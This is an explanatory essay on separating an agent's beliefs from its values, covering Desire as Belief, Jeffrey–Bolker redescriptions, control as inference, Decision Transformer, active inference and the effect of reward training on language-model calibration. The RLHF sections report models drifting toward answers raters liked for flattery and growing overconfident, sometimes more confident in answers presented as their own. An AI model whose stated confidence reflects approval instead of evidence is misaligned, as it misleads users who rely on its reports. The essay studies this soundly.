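Lewis assumes that "*A* is good" expresses the same proposition for every agent at every time. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. If "*A* is good" means "I approve of *A*", its content depends on the agent's state of mind and can change as she learns. The equation can then still hold after the colleague's remark, because "good" may now pick out a different set of possibilities.

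Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. He argued that for almost any degree of desire, one can find some proposition with a matching probability, but nothing makes that proposition a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories make such claims depend on the agent. On one common view, the right act is the one with the greatest expected good, given the agent's own probabilities, so what is right for her changes with them.

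The reply may save the philosophical thesis, but the version about approval gives a designer little help. A robot can't have accurate beliefs about what it approves of unless it has attitudes of approval, and those attitudes would themselves be desires.

### Expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's proof but give their own counterexample to Desire as Belief. Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and will drown without help. Their friend is 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis implies that she should desire this to degree 0.95. She finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, so the probability that saving both would be good would have to be about 1.9, which is impossible. To satisfy the thesis, she could be no more than about 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, she could be at most one-sixth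 sure that saving any given one would be good.

The example depends on treating goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects goodness from it:

U(*A*) = Σ *i* · P(the world is good to degree *i* | *A*)

The friend can now be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 1 and that saving both would be good to degree 2. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this equation follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule once each possible world has a degree of goodness. They also have to explain how U(*A*) can fall to 0 when the agent learns *A*, since learning *A* doesn't change any probability already conditional on *A*. They answer that the degrees of goodness are values measured from what the agent already takes for granted, so each world's number changes as she learns.

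A robot that isn't sure what its owner wants could choose actions by their expected goodness. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting the hall vacuumed tonight, which would make vacuuming worth 10, and 0.3 to the noise waking a baby, which would make it worth −20. Vacuuming then has an expected goodness of 1. If new evidence lowers the first probability to 0.6 and raises the second to 0.4, the expected goodness falls to −2 and the robot should not vacuum. Its desire has responded to evidence about what is worth doing, but the design still needs both probabilities and a scale of goodness.

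*A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) challenges even Broome's thesis, proving that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) argues that one can escape Lewis's original proof by adopting causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) replies that versions of the proof still work under several formulations of causal decision theory, and objects on other grounds to the formulation that blocks them. The philosopher Douglas Campbell argues that one of Lewis's assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles. The example of Ann and Bob is more secure than Lewis's proof because it doesn't use Invariance and also works under causal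 decision theory.

### Different beliefs and values behind the same preferences

Hájek and Pettit mention in a footnote that whether Desire as Belief holds depends partly on how one chooses the numbers. Halving every utility changes no preference, but it breaks the equation. In Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics, the probabilities can change too. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

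P′(*A*) = P(*A*) · (*c*U(*A*) + *d*)

U′(*A*) = (*a*U(*A*) + *b*) / (*c*U(*A*) + *d*)

as long as the constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* meet three conditions:

- *c*U(*A*) + *d* is positive for every *A* that has a positive probability, so that no probability becomes negative.
- *c*U(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
- *ad* − *bc* is positive, so that the ranking stays the same.

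The last condition works because the difference between two new utilities is

U′(*A*) − U′(*B*) = (*ad* − *bc*) · (U(*A*) − U(*B*)) / [(*c*U(*A*) + *d*) · (*c*U(*B*) + *d*)]

Everything on the right except U(*A*) − U(*B*) is positive, so *A* ranks above *B* under U′ exactly when it does under U. When *c* = 0, the formulas reduce to an ordinary change in the scale of utility.

Suppose someone gives rain and sun a probability of 0.5 each, with values of −1 and 1. Setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 turns the probabilities into 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for sun, and the values into −2 and 2/3. Other values of *c* give further descriptions of the same preferences:

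| *c* | Probability of sun | Value of sun | Probability of rain | Value of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.95 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.05 | −10 |

The person in the first row expects rain and would be delighted by sun, while the person in the last row is almost sure of sun and dreads rain. Any *c* between −1 and 1 is allowed, so the probability of sun could be any number between 0 and 1. The range depends on the limits of the utilities. If they had neither an upper nor a lower limit, any *c* other than 0 would make some probability negative, so the preferences would fix the probabilities.

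When *c* is positive, probability shifts towards the better outcomes, as in wishful thinking. The utilities change to compensate, so an observer can't tell a wishful thinker from a sober person with different values by their preferences alone.

The walker with the umbrella gave rain a probability of 0.6 and took the umbrella, which scored 5 against 4 for leaving it. Jeffrey's theory also gives her acts probabilities. If she starts with even odds of taking the umbrella, then with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.55, taking it scores 4.76 and leaving it scores 4.21, so she still takes it. But an observer who accepts this description must also accept that the probability of rain is 0.6 if she takes the umbrella and only 0.35 if she leaves it, as though leaving it were a sign of good weather. An observer who knows that she sees no such connection can rule out this description and every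 other one in which *c* is not 0.

Showing her a new forecast wouldn't determine which of the two descriptions was right to begin with. If she updates by Bayes' rule, both descriptions change in step and still give the same ranking of every proposition. The forecast could still help us tell whether she has changed her mind about the weather since yesterday.

### Probability and "shouldness"

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed replacing utility with the product of probability and utility, which he called "shouldness". For the person with even odds of rain and sun, rain has a shouldness of −0.5 and sun of 0.5. Shouldness adds up across separate events in the same way as probability, whereas utilities have to be averaged. The utility of an event is its shouldness divided by its probability. Jeffrey and Bolker's transformations then become simple mixtures of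 the two measures:

new probability = *c* · shouldness + *d* · probability

new shouldness = *a* · shouldness + *b* · probability

Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* presents a geometric version, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its shouldness, so steeper arrows represent more desirable events. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes the events' probabilities and shouldness but keeps them in the same order of desirability, as long as no arrow passes the vertical.

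On Demski's reading, this makes Jeffrey and Bolker's theory more realistic than the better-known theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which takes probabilities as given and requires the agent to have preferences over every possible gamble. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires only preferences that reflect her current beliefs, and it leaves some "wiggle room" between how likely she thinks something is and how much she cares about it. Experience partly supports this. Someone who refuses to fly after reading about a crash may not know whether she overestimates the risk or simply dreads crashing, though asking her how many flights in a million she thinks crash can often reveal which.

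The mathematics also requires an agent to have two numbers for each event, though the agent can store different mixtures of probability and value. Shouldness, which is probability times utility, doesn't determine which events the agent prefers. Two events with a shouldness of 0.1 have utilities of 1 and 0.2 if their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. Probability alone doesn't determine preference either, since two people can agree on the chance of rain when one wants it and the other doesn't.

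An agent's probabilities and values can both change over time. Standard decision theory holds values fixed while the agent learns facts, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to agents that also refine their values. It proves a theorem about the value of this refinement, modelled on the theorem about the value of information. The extended framework covers both learning facts and refining values, but keeps them distinct.

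### The complete class theorem

Active inference researchers often support their use of priors with a result that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. A decision rule specifies an act for each observation, and a loss function specifies how bad each act is in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either optimal for some prior or a limit of such optimal rules.

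Active inference researchers usually state the complete class theorem more broadly, saying that for any behaviour and any loss function, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. They conclude that Bayesian theory can't prescribe rational choices and can only describe them in terms of a person's priors. So some psychiatric researchers try to estimate the priors that best explain a patient's decisions.

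The broad version is too strong. Suppose the walker also owns a broken umbrella, and carrying it has a utility of 0 in rain and 4 in dry weather. Carrying a working umbrella has a utility of 5 in both, so no prior about the weather makes the broken one the best choice. If she takes the broken one, an observer could explain her choice only by changing the loss function, for example by supposing that she is fond of it.

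For admissible behaviour, though, the theorem shows how easily a change in values can offset a change in beliefs. An expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so halving the probability of a state and doubling every utility in it leaves the total unchanged. The table compares three descriptions of the walker, and she takes the umbrella in all of them. The last description halves the probability of rain and adjusts the utilities to compensate.

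| | Original | Jeffrey–Bolker version | Reweighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain if she takes it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of rain if she leaves it | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Utility of taking it, rain / dry | 5 / 5 | 4.76 / 4.76 | 10 / 2.86 |
| Utility of leaving it, rain / dry | 0 / 10 | 0 / 6.45 | 0 / 5.71 |
| Score for taking it | 5 | 4.76 | 5 |
| Score for leaving it | 4 | 4.21 | 4 |

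In the reweighted version, her taking the umbrella is still not a sign of the weather, but her preference between rain and dry weather reverses. If she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, rain is now worth 5 to her on average and dry weather 4.29, compared with 2.5 and 7.5 in the original. Her choices wouldn't rule this version out, because she never chooses the weather, but Jeffrey's theory would, because it also considers which weather she would rather hear about.

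Such a redescription can also get an agent's beliefs wrong. The robot that minimised expected free energy chose the unexplored corridor over a 90 per cent chance of charging, partly to gain information. An observer who assumed that it cared only about being charged would conclude that it thought the corridor was at least 90 per cent likely to have a charger, when its actual estimate was 60 per cent.

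Active inference treats an agent's preferences as priors, but the theorem can't show that priors could replace a loss function, because it yields a prior only after someone has supplied a loss function.

### Describing an agent and building one

An agent's behaviour may therefore not be enough to separate its beliefs from its values. This is a problem for someone trying to work out what an existing agent believes and wants, but it isn't a reason to design an agent without that separation, since the designer chooses which numbers represent probabilities and which represent values.

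The designer also has evidence that doesn't come from the agent's preferences, such as weather records. If half the recorded days were sunny, a forecaster that always gives sun a probability of 0.5 has an average surprise of 0.69 nats a day, compared with 0.84 for one that always gives 0.75. Both forecasts can fit the same preferences, but training the forecaster on the records will produce the first.

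For an agent with one goal that never changed, the difference might not matter, since its utilities could keep compensating for the distorted probabilities. But suppose the person in the weather example starts selling ice cream, and a day at the stall earns her 10 if it is sunny and loses her 15 if it rains. With the probability of sun at 0.5, opening the stall has an expected value of −2.5, so she should stay at home. With the redescribed probability of 0.75, the expected value is 3.75, so she would open the stall and lose an average of 2.5 a day. She could recalculate the redescribed probability for the new goal, but she would need the original 0.5 to do so.

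## Planning by assuming success

The ice-cream seller lost money by using a probability of sun that suited an older goal. An agent can similarly distort its own probabilities if it plans by assuming that it has succeeded and inferring what it probably did. Researchers call this way of planning control as inference. It merges beliefs and desires in the sense of *same inference*. The cleaning robot used it when it assumed that it had docked and became certain that the charger was in the hall.

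Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. The designer starts with a model of how the world responds to each action, and adds a variable for whether each step went well. Higher rewards make this more likely:

P(success | state, action) = exp(reward)

The agent treats success as something it has observed and uses Bayes' rule to infer its actions. If it had no initial preference between actions, the posterior probability of any sequence of states and actions is proportional to

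P(the world responds in this way to these actions) × exp(total reward)

A positive reward would make exp(reward) greater than 1, so it could not be a probability. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward fixes this without changing the result.

An agent that plans by assuming success can use the same algorithms it uses to estimate hidden states. This works well when every action has only one possible result, because the most probable sequence is then the one with the highest reward. The method has difficulty when results depend partly on luck.

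### A sure reward and a gamble

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.5, so an agent that maximised expected reward would take the sure 1. Control as inference gives the two options these weights:

sure reward: *e*¹ = 2.72

gamble: 0.1 × *e*⁵ + 0.9 × *e*⁰ = 15.74

The agent therefore gambles with a probability of 15.74 / (15.74 + 2.72), or 85 per cent. Winning contributes 14.84 of the gamble's 15.74, so if the agent assumes that it gambled and succeeded, it puts the chance that it won at 94 per cent. The agent has no new evidence about the odds. It raised its estimate from 10 per cent only because winning would be good, which is wishful thinking.

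Bayes' rule correctly implies that if someone gambled and things went well, she probably won. The mistake is to use that probability to decide whether to gamble.

Levine explains the mistake as assuming that the agent can control the world's response as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true odds. The logarithm of the gamble's weight is 2.76, which equals an expected reward of 4.71 (at an imagined 94 per cent chance of winning) minus a penalty of 1.96 nats, the KL divergence between the imagined odds and the real ones. A real agent can't improve its odds by accepting a penalty. A penalty on unrealistic predictions, like the one in de Vries's design, is only a partial safeguard, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

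### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's repair is to make the agent's predictions match the known dynamics and starting state, so that inference can change only its choice of action. The agent still minimises one quantity, the KL divergence between its own distribution over what will happen and the posterior given success. But the probabilities of the world's responses are now the same in both distributions and cancel out. What remains for the agent to maximise is

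expected reward + entropy of its choice

The solution is to choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of its expected reward. The weights are *e*¹ = 2.72 for the sure reward and *e*^0.5 = 1.65 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure reward 62 per cent of the time. Its estimate of the chance of winning stays at 10 per cent. It still gambles fairly often because the entropy term favours variety, but that term matters less as the rewards grow.

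| Rewards multiplied by | Exact inference: chance of having won, given gambling and success | Exact inference: takes the sure reward | Odds held fixed: takes the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 94% | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 0.3% | 73% |

Stronger desires, represented by larger rewards, therefore make exact inference worse and the repaired version better. When rewards are very large, an agent using exact inference always picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is, while an agent using the repaired version always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

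The repair restores the separation between belief and desire while keeping a single objective. Bayes' rule treats the agent's choice and the gamble's result both as unknowns, so assuming success changes the probabilities of both. The designer has to specify which one the agent controls, so that reward can influence the choice but not the odds of the gamble. Only evidence about the gamble should change those odds. This is the direction-of-fit distinction again, expressed as a rule about which probabilities the planner may adjust.

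Levine calls freezing the dynamics "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from ordinary probabilistic models, but shows that it is an example of structured variational inference, which approximates a posterior using a restricted family of distributions. That this approximation gives better decisions than the exact posterior suggests that the exact posterior is not what the agent needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". The restriction also matters for agents that are still learning how the world works. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that under a common alternative approximation that lacks this restriction, the agent's estimates of what follows an action are biased towards states of high value.

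A designer could instead change how success depends on reward, for example by making the probability of success a fifth of the reward. The sure option would then succeed with probability 0.2 and the gamble with probability 0.1, so an agent using exact inference would choose the sure option two-thirds of the time. This improves the choice but makes the belief worse, because an agent that assumed it had gambled and succeeded would now be certain that it had won.

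*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses a logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. With this curve, the agent in our example chooses the sure reward 57 per cent of the time, and its believed chance of winning rises only to 18 per cent. However, the result depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. If she subtracts 5 from every reward, which shouldn't affect preferences, the agent gambles 76 per cent of the time. The paper's own reason for using the sigmoid is that, with the exponential, the speed at which rewards drift over time cancels out of its equations, so it can't affect how far ahead the agent plans.

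### When the agent doesn't know the odds

The repaired agent knows that the gamble pays out one time in ten. An agent that is still learning may not know the odds. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that control as inference then ignores the agent's uncertainty about them.

The simplest example has *N* actions. One gives a reward of 1, most of the others give 0.999, and the last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. An agent with at least four choices ahead should try the unknown action once, because it can keep using the action if it is good and drop it if it is bad. Averaged over the two possibilities, the agent's total reward is then 1.5 lower than if it had known the answer from the start. With Thompson sampling, which picks one of the two possibilities at random according to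 its probability and acts as if it were true, the total is 2 lower.

Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on control as inference, uses only the unknown action's average reward, which is 0. Its loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. With ten actions, it would try the unknown one about once in 25 choices, or about once in 1,300 if the rewards were five times as large.

O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend another method, K-learning, which loses at most 2.2. It takes the exponential average over the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, but not over luck within that world. With ten actions and rewards multiplied by five, an agent using K-learning would at first choose the unknown action 89 per cent of the time. The same kind of formula went wrong in the gamble, but it helps here because one try settles the question and the optimism then disappears. The agent still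 gives even odds that the unknown action is good, and the optimism affects only its choice. In larger problems, K-learning approximates this by adding a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

Another test of the methods used DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. To reach it, the agent has to move right at every step and take a small penalty each time. On a grid with 20 rows and columns, random moves would succeed about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning continued to learn efficiently as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning didn't. The results were similar when small neural networks replaced the tables of values.

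These tasks were designed to require exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms based on control as inference can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and leave open whether K-learning works in large, complex environments. Their result shows that holding the odds fixed solves the problem of false luck but doesn't determine when the agent should learn the odds.

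### Asking a sequence model for a high return

An agent can also plan by assuming success when it has no explicit model of the world. Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the history so far and the return, which is the total reward still to come. To use it, a designer specifies a high return and the agent takes the predicted action. This procedure does not hold the probabilities of chance events fixed.

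In our gamble, someone gambled and won in every recorded episode with a return of 5. A model asked for 5 would therefore always gamble, and average 0.5. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, designed a task in which asking for even a modest return leads to bad choices. One action always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble returns 1 half the time, so it accounts for a third of the recorded episodes with a return of 1. A model asked for a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time. The gamble loses 2.5 on average, so the model's average return is −0.17. More recordings wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions.

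Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which sorts episodes into groups before training the model. It chooses the groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict how the world responds to an action. Wins and losses from the same gamble then go in the same group, and the designer asks for a group's average return instead of the return of a single lucky episode. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which learns deliberately cautious estimates of the value of each action. The table shows each method's best average score, where the maximum is 1.

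| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four opponent failed to play in the right-hand column a fifth of the time, so some recorded wins came from poor moves that went unpunished. The paper's text gives the return-conditioned model's average as no more than 0.2, but its table gives 0.80, so the size of the effect in this game is unclear. In 2048, a sliding-number puzzle, training on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5 per cent of them didn't improve Decision Transformer. The tests used only three random seeds, but the gambling result also follows from arithmetic.

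Paster and colleagues prove a general condition that explains the results. With unlimited data, this kind of model can reliably achieve a goal only if learning that an episode achieved it gives no extra information about how the world responded to the actions. ESPER is designed to meet this condition by choosing suitable goals, much as Levine does by freezing the dynamics, but it needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics. Many standard tests for these agents, such as simulated walking and Atari games, have almost no randomness, which helps explain why the problem was easy to miss.

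Assuming success does less harm when each attempt either succeeds or fails. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses agents that imitate the actions in successful episodes, and describes this as a single step of improvement on the recorded behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot has tried two chargers equally often, one of which works 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The better charger accounts for 60 per cent of the successful trips, so imitating those trips raises the robot's success rate from 75 to 78 per cent. Always using the better charger would raise it to 90 per cent. Actions here gain weight only in proportion to how often they succeed, so a large prize cannot lead the robot to favour an action that rarely works.

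### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Merging everything into one inference can distort an agent's beliefs even when no reward is involved. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. But if the model then has to choose a box without knowing what the expert knew, it picks one at random and becomes certain that the prize is inside.

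The model has treated its own choice as though the expert had made it, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. They propose treating the agent's action as an intervention, which can affect what happens next but gives no evidence about what was already true. In Bayes' rule, this means leaving out the probability that the expert would have chosen the action in each possible situation. The chance that the chosen box contains the prize then stays at one half.

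The paper uses a simulated expert and five slot machines to show how the error builds up. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert, who knows which is best, chooses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33 per cent, so the model is more confident in machine 3 after losing than it was before choosing it.

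Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. In the last five rounds of each run, 15 choices in total per version, the version that treated its actions as evidence chose the best machine 5 times, all in the same run. The version that treated its actions as interventions chose it 14 times. Three runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they illustrate what the calculation predicts.

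The same argument applies to goals. When a designer asks a model for the prize, conditioning on the prize treats her request as evidence about which box contains it, though the request provides none. Ortega and colleagues conclude that planning by conditioning on a goal doesn't work in general when something relevant is hidden.

Language models can make a similar mistake, because the text they generate becomes part of the input for their next prediction. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and later repeats this after a customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear. Training can correct the mistake if an expert shows what she would have done after each of the model's actions, but recordings alone don't generally contain this information. So a designer who keeps reward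 out of a model's predictions may still need to mark which parts of its history the model produced itself.

### Whether active inference avoids the problem

Control as inference represents a goal with a separate variable for success, whereas active inference represents it as a prior over outcomes. Millidge, Seth and colleagues consider this the main difference between them in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020). They argue that control as inference keeps a "strict separation" between its model of the world and its goals, while active inference biases the model towards the outcomes the agent prefers. In return, active inference rewards the agent for gaining information, whereas control as inference explores only by varying its actions at random.

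This comparison overstates the importance of the separate variable. Levine's model also has one, yet exact inference in it still raised the chance of winning to 94 per cent. Millidge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's predictions follow the true dynamics, and they note that agents without this assumption typically seek risk. The assumption therefore keeps the goal from distorting the agent's beliefs, wherever the designer stores that goal.

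The algorithm in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) predicts the consequences of each action and then scores them by expected free energy. But earlier, the paper describes agents that imagine being at the end of their preferred paths and infer which actions probably led there. Descriptions like this can make active inference sound like exact inference from assumed success.

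An agent of this kind handles the gamble sensibly. If its preferred probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), and it chooses plans with probabilities based on their scores, it takes the sure reward 62 per cent of the time, the same as the repaired version of control as inference. If the result of the gamble is a hidden fact that playing would reveal, the agent also gets credit for 0.33 nats of information, and the figure falls to 54 per cent. In both cases, it still believes the chance of winning is 10 per cent.

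Other versions of active inference don't have this protection automatically. Much of the difference between active inference and control as inference is notation, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) shows how to convert between them. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from a method of control by inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) finds that one version published in 2018 is an approximate form of control as inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model that multiplies the predicted observations by a factor for the preferred ones. If that factor were proportional to exp(reward), exact inference in such a model would again choose the gamble 85 per cent of the time.

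Active inference researchers now recognise the problem. Nuijten lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning by inference. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary inference with preferences in the model lets an agent's estimates settle on lucky states that its actions can't bring about. They also argue that adding a reward for information doesn't turn this into proper planning. They add a correction that penalises uncertainty about which action to take, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions that lacked either this correction or the terms that reward information.

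In our gamble, penalising random choices wouldn't be enough if inference could still change the odds. The gamble would keep its inflated value of 2.76, compared with 1 for the sure reward, and the agent would take it every time. To prevent this, the agent's predictions of what follows each action would also have to match the true odds.

Active inference has a better claim to solving the exploration problem. Sajid and colleagues argue in *Active Inference* that their agents avoid the failure O'Donoghue and colleagues describe, because they represent their uncertainty and consider what each plan would lead to. In the example with one unknown action, trying it provides 0.69 nats of information, which counts in its favour however many other actions there are. But trying it also lowers expected reward by 1, so an agent that picks the fixed plan with the best score has the same problem as the robot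 with the unexplored corridor. With the original rewards, the agent never tries the unknown action. If the rewards are halved, it tries the action even on its last choice.

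## How reward training mixes likelihood and approval in language models

Language models merge beliefs and desires in the sense of *same training*. A developer first trains a network to predict text, then adjusts the same weights so that it produces text people approve of. If the finished model gives an answer a probability of 83 per cent, that figure may come partly from evidence that the answer is true and partly from raters having liked similar answers.

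### From predicting text to earning reward

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns from a huge body of text to give each next word a high probability. Its training loss is the average surprise (negative log probability) per word. The resulting base model defines a probability distribution over texts.

The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. For problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

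Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why reward can't be the only objective. The model would do best by putting all its probability on the one text with the highest reward. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because any probability given to the second-best text lowers the average. In practice, researchers have seen text become less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀ is the base model, π the new model and *r*(*x*) the reward for text *x*, the new model maximises

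average of *r*(*x*) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure. The best possible model is

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp( *r*(*x*)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, is short. The objective can be rewritten as β ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* ), and Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

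Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the base model gives A a probability of 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. Raters give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. B's weight becomes 0.4 × *e*² = 2.96 while A's stays at 0.6, so B's new probability is 2.96 / 3.56, or 83 per cent. The objective is then 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the unchanged base model and 0.54 for a model that always answers B.

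| β | New probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

Korbak and his co-authors point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the "evidence" is the assumption that the text is good. They connect this Bayesian view with control as inference and active inference, and prefer it to the usual picture of a policy maximising reward.

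The mathematics is correct, but whether the update is reasonable depends on why the raters preferred B. Their approval is evidence that B is true if they looked up the answer, but not if they preferred B because it was more flattering. The formula raises B's probability by the same amount in both cases. In the second case, anyone who takes the result as an estimate of the truth makes the same mistake as someone who raises the odds of a gamble because winning would be good.

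Someone who sees only the 83 per cent can't work out the base probability. It could be 40 per cent with a reward of 1, or 60 per cent with a reward of 0.6, much as different combinations of probability and value fit the same preferences in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. A developer who knew β and the rewards could divide out their effect and recover the base probability, but a chatbot's user knows neither.

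Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve this. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer, and A is correct in 60 per cent of questions like this one. The average reward is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Training raises the probability that the model answers A from 60 to 69 per cent when β is 0.5, and to 92 per cent when β is 0.1. This happens because the model would earn the highest average reward by choosing the likelier answer every time.

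Real training only roughly follows the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and some developers leave the penalty out. The formula is still a good guide to which way reward pushes a model's probabilities.

### Calibration before and after reward training

If a model gives 83 per cent to an answer that is true 40 per cent of the time, its output no longer expresses a well-founded belief. The estimate of 40 per cent might still survive somewhere in the network's internal activations. Most of the measurements are of outputs, so they don't show whether it does.

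Researchers usually test calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect and 0.3 means confidence is off by 30 percentage points on average.

There is good reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Like the forecaster trained on weather records, an overconfident base model could reduce its average surprise by lowering its confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining is likely to make such easy improvements if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument from the slope of the loss in *Why Language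 Models Hallucinate*. Neither argument applies to a reward for being right, because that reward does not penalize overconfidence.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents the best-known measurement. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, the match was much worse. The two versions did equally well on average in multiple-choice exams, so the second hadn't simply become less knowledgeable.

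Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to open questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated; those that reasoned step by step before answering were not, even though they had no reward training. Some of the miscalibration in current models may therefore come from reasoning rather than reward training.

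*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods using one small model and seven tasks. Training the model to imitate examples tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training it to maximise a reward made it overconfident. More imitation training after the reward training restored the calibration.

Models seem less well calibrated when researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematical problems in every model it tested, even before training with checkable rewards, which then made the overconfidence worse. A model can have calibrated probabilities over its answers without having learned to report them, so this is consistent with the findings about base models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of guessing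 an author's age. For five of the six, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

A model's confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The answer is equally likely to be true in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong.

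### Agreeing with the user

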